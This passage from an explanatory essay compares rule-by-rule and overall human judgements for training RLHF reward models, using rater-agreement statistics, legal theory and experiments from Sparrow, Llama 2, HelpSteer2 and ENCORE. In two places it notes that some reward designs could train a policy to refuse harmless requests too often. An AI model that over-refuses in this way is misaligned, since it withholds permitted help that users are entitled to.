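The reward model can learn that gap only from the comparisons it is trained on. Suppose one pair in a thousand compares a reply that has this fault with a similar one that doesn't. A dataset of 15,000 comparisons, roughly the size that Wu and colleagues used for their baseline, would contain about 15 such pairs. If raters rejected the faulty reply in 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate would run from about 52% to 96%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.1 to 3.1.

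If the data contains no such pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate. It may have learned from other comparisons that raters dislike answers that don't fit the user's circumstances, in which case it could well penalise the American accounts too. It may also have learned that raters like long, specific answers, and so give the reply a high score. An overall judgement allows an unlisted fault to affect the reward, which a fixed list does not, but it doesn't guarantee that the fault will.

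### What an overall label conceals

Suppose the faulty reply is also much warmer than its rival. If raters add 2 points for the warmth and subtract 1.39 for the fault, the faulty reply leads by 0.61 and wins about 65% of the time. The win rate would be the same if raters never noticed the fault and added 0.61 for the warmth, or if they added 5 for the warmth and subtracted 4.39 for the fault. If warmth and the fault always occur together in the data, the developer cannot tell these explanations apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

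An average can also hide disagreement between raters. If raters reject the faulty reply 80% of the time, each of them might reject it four times out of five, or four fifths of them might always reject it while the rest never do, perhaps because they know nothing about American pensions. The score gap is ln 4 in both cases, but the developer would want to respond to them differently.

A developer could recover the raters' implicit weights by labelling warmth and the fault separately in each reply and measuring how much each one shifts the raters' choices. But this requires the separate judgements that the overall question was meant to avoid. The weights would also describe an average rater, and would be reliable only for features that vary independently in the data.

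The weights in overall labels are also hard to change. A developer with rule scores who decides that financial advice should count twice as heavily can double one number and retrain the policy on the existing labels. With overall labels, the weighting is part of each choice, so the developer has to instruct raters again and collect new comparisons, or build a separate detector for financial advice, which would be a rule score. Explicit weights are easier to inspect and correct, but they aren't necessarily better. A developer can choose them badly, and many rubrics give equal weight to criteria of very unequal importance.

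### When to decide what counts

Legal theorists have long argued over a similar choice between rules, which apply whatever the circumstances, and standards, which depend on them. A law against driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a law against driving at excessive speed in bad weather is a standard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) uses these examples to explain the distinction, which *Law Informs Code* (2022) had also drawn on for AI alignment.

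Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. He treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be simple or very detailed. By the timing test, rule judgements use content that a developer fixed in advance, while an overall judgement lets the rater decide what matters after seeing both replies. "Which is better?" is more open than most legal standards. "Reasonable care" at least indicates that danger to other people is what matters, and Llama 2's question about which reply was safer is closer to that kind of standard.

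Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create, whereas standards take more work to interpret and apply. The first point carries over to RLHF, because somebody has to draft the rules, test them and write the provisos. The second often doesn't, because a rater who works through a list gives a separate verdict on every item, whereas a court applies only the few rules relevant to a case. Wu and colleagues' workers could compare four answers in the time it took to mark the errors in one, so the more open question took less time per answer.

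He also argues that people are more likely to comply with rules, because they can easily find out what the law requires before they act. In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes a reply and the reward comes afterwards, whether the reply is judged rule by rule or as a whole. Knowing a rule's content in advance therefore mainly helps raters, who can consult it before they label. It might help the policy more directly in systems that retrieve a developer's written principles and reason about them before answering. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems now do this.

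*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) makes the bolder argument that the cost comparison is "flipped" for AI. On this view, rules are too brittle to specify what an AI agent should do, while a model can learn a standard from data without waiting for a court to settle its meaning. This is plausible for legal standards such as reasonable care, which courts have applied in many published decisions. But a developer who wants a model to learn what makes a good reply about savings has to pay raters for examples, so the cost of applying the standard moves into data collection. The 15 relevant pairs left the size of the penalty very uncertain.

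### Why written rules run out

Overall choices between outputs leave it unclear which features a reward model should reward. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same kind of uncertainty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he compared two ways of teaching a boy to behave in church. One father says that every man and boy must take off his hat. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy might wonder whether he must use the same hand, whether he must do it slowly, and whether the hat has to go under the seat.

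Hart's main point, though, is that the spoken rule is less certain than it looks. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this open texture and gives two reasons for it besides the vagueness of words. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. In the park example, they haven't weighed children's pleasure in toy cars against the quiet of the park.

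Sparrow's rule on financial advice has the same gap. If a user asks the model to play a stockbroker in a story set in 1928, and the character recommends railway shares, the proviso about general investment questions doesn't settle whether the reply breaks the rule. A rater still has to answer yes or no. In effect, the rater decides how the rule applies to such cases, but the training data doesn't distinguish that answer from one about a clear case.

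Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Lon Fuller's objection to Hart that a rule's wording can never determine an outcome by itself, even in cases that look plain. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer criticises Hart from the other side, rejecting the claim that law is necessarily more open-textured than its language, with legal rules always open to unforeseen exceptions. Developers can partly choose how open their rules are, because the instructions can tell raters to apply the words literally or to allow exceptions that serve the rule's purpose. Literal reading should make labels more predictable, but Hart warns that it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

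Many of the principles that developers write for AI are worded as rules but leave much to the rater's judgment. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five language-model graders whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one grader disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding test, since five graders who each independently said yes 87% of the time would disagree in half of all cases. But for two principles, one of which asked for "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the graders disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. Applying that principle takes almost as much judgment as deciding which reply is better.

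He and colleagues then gave the graders instructions modelled on the methods judges use to read statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. They tested 12 of these on the five most disputed principles. Graders generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. The benefit varied, and only a few instructions helped with the principle about humanity's benefit. Hart would have expected some disagreement to remain, because instructions for interpreting rules are themselves general rules that need interpretation.

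Courts also narrow the gaps through precedent. A judge decides a hard case and gives reasons, and later judges follow the decision. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) argues that such decisions could fill in the meaning of general rules for AI as they do in law, and Kolt and colleagues observe that guidance on a principle like fairness is still limited to a few short scenarios. Raters' labels are a poor substitute for precedent because one rater's verdict doesn't bind the next rater and usually comes without reasons. The reward model also blends conflicting verdicts instead of resolving them.

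In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) concludes that rules and cases depend on each other, because a rule gets its content from examples and a case is useful only once someone has said which of its features matter. He proposes that AI systems draft rules together with examples of how they apply, and that people respond to both. In rating work, this could mean recording the decision about the 1928 stockbroker, with the reason for it, and showing it to later raters. They would still have to decide whether a new case is similar enough, which Hart considered unavoidable with precedent too.

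Hart's account of where rules work best also bears on the choice of formula. He thought rules suit acts so important that very few accompanying circumstances would change our view of them, such as killing. Threats in a chatbot's replies are a reasonable candidate. If a developer writes a rule against threats for that reason, averaging its score with 22 others makes little sense, because good conduct elsewhere can then offset the threat. A minimum or a strict group suits such a rule better. An average suits qualities like completeness and brevity, where giving up some of one for more of the other can improve the reply.

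## Experiments in which people judge the same outputs in different ways

While developing Sparrow in 2022, DeepMind asked people to judge the same outputs using both a list of specific rules and one general question about harm. Using the same outputs is necessary to find out whether the question itself changes raters' answers.

### One broad question and a list of narrow ones

Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues between crowd workers and the language model Chinchilla, which they had given a prompt that demonstrated good conversational behaviour. In 538 dialogues, the worker tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, the worker tried to make it break a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", and the instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. A random share of the dialogues used a less safe prompt, which made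 violations easier to provoke.

Different raters then judged every dialogue against every rule, including the general one. Two people answered each question independently, and nobody judged more than five rules on the same dialogue, to avoid fatigue. The experiment needed this extra round because Sparrow's ordinary data lacked judgments on most rules for any given dialogue.

The narrow instruction changed the conversations before anyone labelled them. Workers who aimed at one rule were more likely to get that rule broken than workers who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the second group seems to have rarely thought of even though it was on their list.

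To measure agreement, the researchers dropped every "unsure" answer from a five-point scale running from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", and reduced the rest to break or follow. They then merged the answers about specific rules into one verdict on whether the dialogue broke any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dropping the "unsure" answers probably raised both figures, and could have raised one more than the other if raters were unsure more often about one kind of question.

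### What merging does to the comparison

Merging two rules into one question can turn disagreement into agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 dialogues for insults and for harassment. Both mark an insult in 10 dialogues, one marks an insult and the other marks harassment in another 10, and neither marks anything in the remaining 80. Alpha is about 0.6 for the insult rule and slightly below zero for the harassment rule, whether the same rater always chooses "insult" in the disputed cases or the two take turns. If the raters are instead asked whether each dialogue broke either rule, alpha is 1 because they agree on every dialogue.

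Merging the answers to several questions into one verdict also accumulates mistakes. Suppose a fifth of dialogues contain a violation that every rater spots, and raters wrongly report a violation in 2% of the clean ones. With a single question, alpha would be about 0.91. With eleven questions, each with its own 2% rate of false reports, a rater would wrongly flag about a fifth of the clean dialogues, and alpha for the merged verdict would fall to about 0.45.

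Sparrow's 0.53 is the net result of both effects, so it is a poor measure of how well raters agreed on any one rule. When Glaese and colleagues calculated alpha rule by rule, the general harm rule was in the middle of the range, and subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions, had low agreement. The experiment therefore shows that pooling the answers to a whole list of narrow questions gave a more repeatable verdict than asking one broad question, but not that a narrow question is always easier to agree on than a broad one.

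The pooled verdict also cost much more. Sparrow's list has eleven specific rules in the categories labelled as harms, so a merged verdict needed at least about that many answers, presumably from several people, given the limit of five rules each. The general verdict needed one answer from one person. A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how much reliability improves when one averages several raters whose errors are independent. If a single rater's reliability is 0.37, the average of two has a reliability of

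$$\frac{2\times 0.37}{1+0.37}\approx 0.54.$$

Treating alpha as a reliability is rough, but it suggests that asking a second person the general question would improve consistency about as much as asking the whole list. A developer who only wants to know whether a dialogue is harmful may not need the list, but it is worth using when they need to know which rule the dialogue broke or want to change the rules later.

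### Error labels, choices and their costs

The general harm question is broad, but it still asks for a yes or no about one dialogue, which is a different task from choosing the best of several replies. When Sparrow's raters chose the best of three, they agreed 67% of the time with ties left out, and alpha was 0.44. That alpha falls between 0.37 and 0.53, but the raters were judging other conversations, many of them factual questions not designed to provoke harm, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three kinds of question.

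Wu and colleagues had the same group of workers mark errors in answers and choose between pairs of answers to the same questions. Two workers each marked errors in 300 answers. They agreed for 83% of sub-sentences on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, for 92% of sentences on whether there was a factual error, and for 85% of answers on whether they were complete. Workers agreed less often on pairwise choices, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the more concrete definitions of errors.

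These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and the correction could change their order. Workers put roughly half of the sub-sentences in the error category, so 83% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.66. They judged 75% of answers incomplete, so 85% agreement corresponds to about 0.60. For factual errors, alpha depends on how common the errors were. If a quarter of sentences contained one, 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.79, but if only a tenth did, it would give 0.56, the lowest of the three. Chance agreement would also be different for pairwise choices, because workers could declare a tie.

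Marking up one answer and comparing four answers in pairs each took six minutes and cost about $1.65. A marked-up answer contained about five sub-sentences, so it yielded several relevance labels, as well as factual labels and a list of what was missing. Comparing four answers yielded six choices, but these contain less information than six independent choices would, because a worker who ranks the answers consistently has settled every pair. Without ties, there are 64 ways to fill in six choices but only 24 ways to rank four answers. But comparison covers four times as many answers, which helps if the policy's mistakes vary a lot from one answer to the next. Having people write answers themselves took much longer, about 15 minutes each.

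Meta also measured how closely raters agreed on overall helpfulness when it compared the finished Llama 2 chat models with competitors. The raters used a seven-point scale, and their agreement on the statistic Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models being compared. Agreement was higher when one model was clearly better than the other.

That range looks similar to Sparrow's figures, but the statistics don't measure the same thing. AC2 can give partial credit when two raters pick neighbouring points on a scale, and it estimates chance agreement differently, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. The earlier example of two raters who each say "no violation" 90% of the time and agree on 91% of outputs gave a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5. Gwet's statistic, which in its yes-or-no form subtracts a chance agreement of only 18%, gives

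$$\frac{0.91-0.18}{1-0.18}\approx 0.89.$$

The same answers can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the statistic. Even if Sparrow and Meta had used the same one, their figures would describe different material, because Sparrow's raters judged attempts to provoke harm and Meta's judged helpfulness.

### Asking about the facts and asking about the rule

If a rule depends only on certain features, asking raters whether something breaks the rule should give the same result as labelling those features and applying the rule mechanically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy and large dogs in the pet code.

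Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any feature as present. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item, which made 40,000 judgements per group for each code.

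Workers who reported features produced more verdicts of violation than the other group. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals where at least a fifth of the feature-based verdicts went against the majority, the share rose to 63%. The gap was therefore largest in cases that reasonable people dispute, which is where a developer most needs guidance.

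Some of the extra violations might come from merging, as with Sparrow's rules. If a worker wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time, 14% of clean items will look like violations. But merging can't explain all of the extra violations, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who didn't. That comparison has a weakness too, since someone who has just called a meal acceptable has little reason to tick "high sugar content" as a justification.

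Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, without stating the rule. Asking about the features before or after the verdict did not significantly change it, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. They favour the interpretation that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. For example, wrongly calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a small mistake in itself, but someone might lose their home if the dog is judged to break the pet code.

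This matters for any reward built from factual checks, including the propositions that Mu and colleagues used and many of the criteria in current rubrics. A developer might decide that a reply gives financial advice if it names an investment. "Many people use index funds for retirement" names one, so it violates this mechanical rule. A person who had read Sparrow's rule might apply its exception for general questions and find the sentence acceptable. Training on the mechanical verdict would teach the policy to avoid sentences that raters accept, which could lead to over-refusal.

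Whether that is an error depends on what the developer wants from the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's verdicts on the rule as the target, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce human judgement. But if the developer has told raters to apply a rule literally, leniency is a mistake, and the feature labels may be closer to what the developer intended. Either way, it would be prudent to ask both questions about a sample of replies before relying on the split version. The size of the gap in these experiments won't transfer directly, because the judges were people looking at photographs and short comments, whereas most rewards built from factual checks now use graders.

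### Scores, choices and the same person twice

People's overall judgements can also change when only the format of the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of overall judgement on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted each pair of scores into a preference, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a win for the first reply, and compared it with the direct choice.

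Scores and direct preferences disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. A disagreement didn't have to be a reversal. Two replies with the same score counted as "equal", so any direct preference between them was a disagreement. Such ties were probably common, since about 80% of replies scored above 4 and people often gave a perfect 7. Annotators also considered the replies closer in quality when the two methods disagreed.

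Ordinary disagreement between people also accounts for some of the mismatch between scores and direct choices. A fourth annotator's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, which is enough to reverse the order of two replies scored 5 and 6. On direct choices, the fourth annotator agreed with the other three's verdict 62.7% of the time, counting half when only one side said "equal". Still, Bansal and colleagues found cases where the format seemed to change what people valued. Annotators gave higher scores to replies packed with information, but favoured accuracy when comparing two replies side by side.

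If scores and choices differ this much when both are overall judgements, some of the difference studies find between yes-or-no rule judgements and pairwise preferences may come from the format rather than the rules.

People also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated or nearly identical items in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings differed by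 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether less consistent raters affect the final label. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average, so the less consistent ratings didn't simply cancel out.

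This result warrants caution because the label flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, but also for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Many of these prompts were presumably near the 50-point line, where any change to the panel could flip the label.

The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's ratings across all prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread in a random selection of that person's ratings, rather than comparing their ratings of the same prompt. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about spotting warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions. Removing raters who look inconsistent could exclude some who make careful distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve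 a reward model.

For questions with several competing considerations, they recommend asking about specific qualities separately and giving raters concrete rubrics with examples. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Both datasets use broad questions, so the results show how unstable broad judgements can be, but not that the same people would judge more consistently rule by rule.

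### How bad a violation is

A yes-or-no label does not record how serious a violation is. Under Sparrow's rule on financial advice, a reply that suggests putting £50 into a savings bond would get the same label as one that tells a user to remortgage her house to buy shares. The developer can give that rule more weight than the others, but the extra weight applies equally to both violations.

Sparrow's five-point scale doesn't solve this, because it recorded how certain a rater was, not how serious the violation was. A rater could be certain about a trivial insult and unsure about dangerous medical advice. The developers then reduced the answers to "break" or "follow", which removed the distinction between "probably" and "definitely". The rule-conditional reward model learned to estimate how likely a violation was, but not how much damage it would do.

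Wu and colleagues collected one measure of severity. When workers marked information missing from an answer, they classified it as part of the answer itself (31%), major supporting information (42%) or minor supporting information (27%). A label of "incomplete" alone would not have distinguished an answer missing its main point from one missing a small detail.

Even when a scale records severity, the developer can lose that information by turning scores into labels. Suppose five people rate the harmfulness of one prompt at 45, 45, 45, 100 and 100, and of another at 55, 55, 55, 0 and 0. A majority vote with a threshold of 50 labels the first prompt harmless and the second harmful, but their average scores are 67 and 33, which makes the first more harmful.

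Overall comparisons keep some information about severity, since a rater who sees the bond and the remortgage side by side can reject the worse one, but the label doesn't record severity as the reason. A follow-up question about how serious the violation is, asked only when a rater reports one, would record both the reason and the degree. Judging from the reactor prompts, these ratings would probably vary more than the yes-or-no answers, so the developer would give up some consistency to get information that matters to the reward.

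### When consistent answers are still wrong

In the pet-code experiment, all twenty people who reported features could call a dog large, while all twenty who read the rule could say that the same dog didn't break the code. Everyone within each group would agree, but at most one of the two verdicts could be the one the developer needs.

A rater can also be consistent while judging something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as practical. Each could repeat their own judgments every time, so a retest wouldn't reveal the problem. If most raters shared one reading, agreement would be high as well, and the reward model would learn that reading even though the instructions never state it.

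Wu and colleagues showed the workers who marked errors a human-written reference answer so that they would all interpret the question in the same way. It also gave the workers an idea of how much background a reply should include. A label of "irrelevant" or "incomplete" may therefore depend partly on the reference answer, which isn't part of the error definitions. The reference answer may also have raised agreement among the workers, and a developer who reused the definitions without it could get different labels.

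Sparrow's raters also learned a particular interpretation of the rules. They first completed five to ten practice tasks and saw an expert's answer and explanation after each one. Glaese and colleagues used ratings only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. This training and screening is sensible for a rule about financial advice, because the developer can decide what the rule covers and correct raters who misread it. Factual labels can be checked even more firmly, by comparing a disputed sentence with the source passage.

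An overall preference is harder to check in this way. If a rater prefers the warm reply about savings because she values encouragement, an expert who prefers the dry one can't simply mark her wrong. Training her to choose the dry one would raise agreement, but her label would then record the expert's priorities instead of the independent opinion the developer wanted to collect.

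## Tests of reward models trained on each kind of judgement

Developers test a reward model by holding back some of the raters' judgements and checking how often the model reproduces them. The result depends on both how well the model has learned and how predictable the held-back judgements are. A model trained on rule judgements and one trained on overall judgements can therefore get very different scores when each is tested on its own kind of judgement, even if they would be equally useful for training an AI.

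### Detecting broken rules

Glaese and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving two models the same test. They took the 538 dialogues in which workers had tried to break a specific rule, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. A dialogue counted as breaking a rule if either of its two raters said so. The rule-conditional reward model learned from the separate labels for each rule. A general safety classifier took only the dialogue as input and learned a single label, which was "unsafe" if the dialogue broke any rule. The test was to detect whether a dialogue broke any rule, and the rule-conditional model's score for each dialogue was its highest violation probability across the rules.

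The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random dialogue with a violation than to a random dialogue without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The rule-conditional model had an AUC of 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training dialogues they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-conditional model did better with half the dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them.

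The test set had only about 161 dialogues. If roughly half of them contained a violation, each AUC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 or 0.07. The gap between the two AUCs is somewhat more certain, because both models were tested on the same dialogues, but its size is still uncertain. The labels were probably noisy too, because one mistaken answer from either rater on any of at least eleven rules was enough to mark a dialogue as unsafe.

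Each training dialogue also gave the rule-conditional model at least eleven labels but the general classifier only one. Labelling half the training set, about 190 dialogues, for the rule-conditional model took roughly 2,100 answers from raters, even with one rater per rule. The same number of answers to a single general question would have labelled about 2,100 dialogues. The rule-conditional model therefore needs fewer dialogues, which is valuable when producing them exposes workers to abuse, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs less rating work.

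Part of the gap may come from the design of the models. The rule-conditional model answered a written question with "yes" or "no", so it could use what Chinchilla had already learned about words like "threatening". The general classifier used a new output layer, which had to learn what "unsafe" meant from fewer than 400 dialogues. A general model that answered a written question about whether Sparrow had said anything harmful would have been a closer comparison.

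The rules also determined which answers counted as correct. Glaese and colleagues left the ratings on the general harm rule out of this test, so a dialogue that was harmful for an unlisted reason counted as safe, and a classifier that flagged it would have been marked wrong. The experiment does support the claim that a model detects violations of a known list of rules better when it is given the list.

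Even that result may not hold equally for every rule. In Sparrow's full training data, the rule against claiming feelings or opinions had 4,302 ratings, 41% of them violations, while the rule against sexual aggression had 284 ratings and about 37 violations. A pooled score can look good even if the model is poor at detecting rarer and possibly more serious violations. The pooled score also used the highest violation probability, whereas Sparrow's reinforcement learning used the average over all rules, which dilutes a single violation.

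### Some judgements are easier to predict

In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues tested each reward model on its own kind of label. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. The preference model picked the answer that workers preferred overall 57.2% of the time, although it was trained on more than twice as many pairs. Guessing would give 50% on either test. Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that judging long answers as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault.

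These were different tasks, however. Workers chose the answers they preferred, while a formula used their corrections to rank answers by completeness. Unlike workers, the formula always ranks the same two answers the same way. Suppose two workers would agree on 65% of pairs, and both are equally likely to depart from an underlying consensus. A model that always predicted the consensus would match a single worker's choice only 77% of the time, and a measured accuracy of 57.2% would correspond to about 63% against the consensus. Noise in the test labels could therefore account for a good part of the gap.

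Answer length also helps make the completeness ranking predictable. The ranking rewards answers that draw on more of the relevant passage sentences, which longer answers tend to do, so a model that always preferred the longer answer would probably do better than chance. A reward model for word count could be almost perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide for training. The gap between 70.9% and 57.2% shows that completeness, as Wu and colleagues defined it, is easier to predict than overall preference, but not that it is a more useful reward.

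Of the other two models, the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly and the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. But if the test data had the same mix of labels as the training data, a model that always answered "no error" would be correct for about 68% of sentences and 52% of sub-sentences. The relevance model therefore improved more on this baseline.

Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. One likely reason is that workers judged background against the human-written reference answer, which the relevance model isn't given. Raters' answers to even a narrow question can be hard to predict if the reward model's input differs from the material the raters used.

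Overall judgements vary in difficulty too. Llama 2's safety model matched raters' choices on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons. It matched them on 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, 56.9% of pairs where both were safe, and 59.9% of pairs where both were unsafe. Choosing between a safe and an unsafe reply is close to a rule judgement, but those pairs made up only 18% of the data. The 64.5% average therefore depends as much on how many close comparisons the test contained as on the model.

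### Separate dimensions and single scores

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and tested each on both kinds of comparison:

| Llama 2 reward model | Accuracy on safety comparisons | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Each model did best on its own dimension, and Meta concluded that separating the two dimensions made the task easier. But Meta didn't report results for a single model trained equally on both, so the benefit of separation is an inference. The helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, comes closest to a joint model, and it scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on safety. The safety model, trained with 10% helpfulness data, scored 7 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness. The table shows that a reward model needs training data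 from the dimension it will judge, but a joint model might have done about as well on both.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison with human raters. Each rater scored two replies on five dimensions (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), then said which reply was better and by how much. The researchers could therefore train one model on ratings and another on preferences, using the same prompts and replies. They fine-tuned all the models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which the better reply is known.

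| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five dimensions | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

With this many comparisons, chance alone could move a score by about a point in either direction, so neither ratings nor preferences clearly won. Training on five dimensions gave no advantage over training on helpfulness alone. Using the strength of preferences made a larger difference, though the method mattered. Llama 2's margin gave no overall improvement here. Wang and colleagues got a better result by multiplying the loss by the strength $m$, which ran from 1 to 3:

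$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Multiplying the loss by 3 is like showing the model the same pair three times, and it doesn't require any particular gap between the scores. If raters called the chosen reply much better and the model already scores it two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.38, compared with 1.31 under Llama 2's larger margin.

The best model was trained on ratings first and then on preferences, which suggests that the two formats provide different information. Raters consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness ratings, so a five-point scale is apparently too coarse to record differences that people notice when they compare replies side by side.

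This comparison covers formats and dimensions. It contains no rule judgements, although a helpfulness rating is close to an overall judgement of a single reply. The labels were also cleaner than most developers could expect, because the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and removed pairs whose average showed no preference. Agreement, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa (another statistic that corrects for chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the increase follows automatically from discarding disagreement.

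Raters also wrote down why they preferred a reply, information that an overall judgement leaves out. A model trained to write out such reasons before choosing scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by the same kind of model trained to give only the choice. Wang and colleagues caution that they had fewer than 7,000 pairs and that raters wrote their reasons in free form, so more structured reasons might work better.

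RewardBench's correct answers come partly from graders' judgements. The best model from this study scored within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading rival, on the difficult chat comparisons labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points below it on those labelled by GPT-4. The rival's training data appears to have included GPT-4's judgements, so its lead there may come mainly from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

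### Which rules predict preferences

Sparrow's reward gave every rule equal weight, which is hard to justify if some rules predict people's preferences much better than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences in *ENCORE*, using ten safety rules on subjects such as discrimination and sexual harassment. They had Llama-3-70B rate both replies in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. The pairs came with human preferences, so the researchers could check how often the preferred reply got the higher rating on each rule.

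Rules with more dispersed ratings predicted preferences less well. The measure of dispersion was entropy,

$$H=-\sum_s p_s\log p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of replies that received score $s$. Entropy is zero if every reply gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. These are strong correlations, but they rest on ten rules. For the weaker one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to −0.45.

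Li and colleagues made each rule's weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5. They argue that widely dispersed ratings resemble random guesses, and they prove that fitting the weights to preferences would give almost no weight to a rule whose ratings are maximally dispersed.

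The proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate the better reply higher, which need not be true. Suppose every preferred reply follows a rule and every rejected reply breaks it. Yes-or-no ratings on that rule would be split evenly and so have the highest possible entropy, yet the rule would predict every preference. A rule that no reply breaks has zero entropy and predicts nothing. The correlation may well hold for these ten rules and this grader, but a developer with a different list should check it before relying on it.

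On RewardBench's safety tests, the entropy-weighted model scored 88.5 and an equally weighted one scored 85.5. The fairest comparison is with a Bradley–Terry reward model that was trained on overall judgements and started from the same pretrained weights, which scored 82.7. Another Bradley–Terry model, without that starting point, scored 66.6. It was good at preferring refusals of dangerous requests, but when a harmless request sounded dangerous, it preferred the helpful reply only 13.6% of the time. Training a policy on that reward would probably make it refuse too many harmless requests.

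The rule-based models learned from a large grader's ratings, whereas the model that scored 66.6 learned from human preferences, which may explain part of the difference. The rule-based models' advantage also depended on how the rules were weighted. When the researchers repeated the test with a different starting model, equal weighting scored 77.7 and entropy weighting scored 83.1, compared with 79.3 for a ready-made preference model.

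### Turning overall judgements into rules

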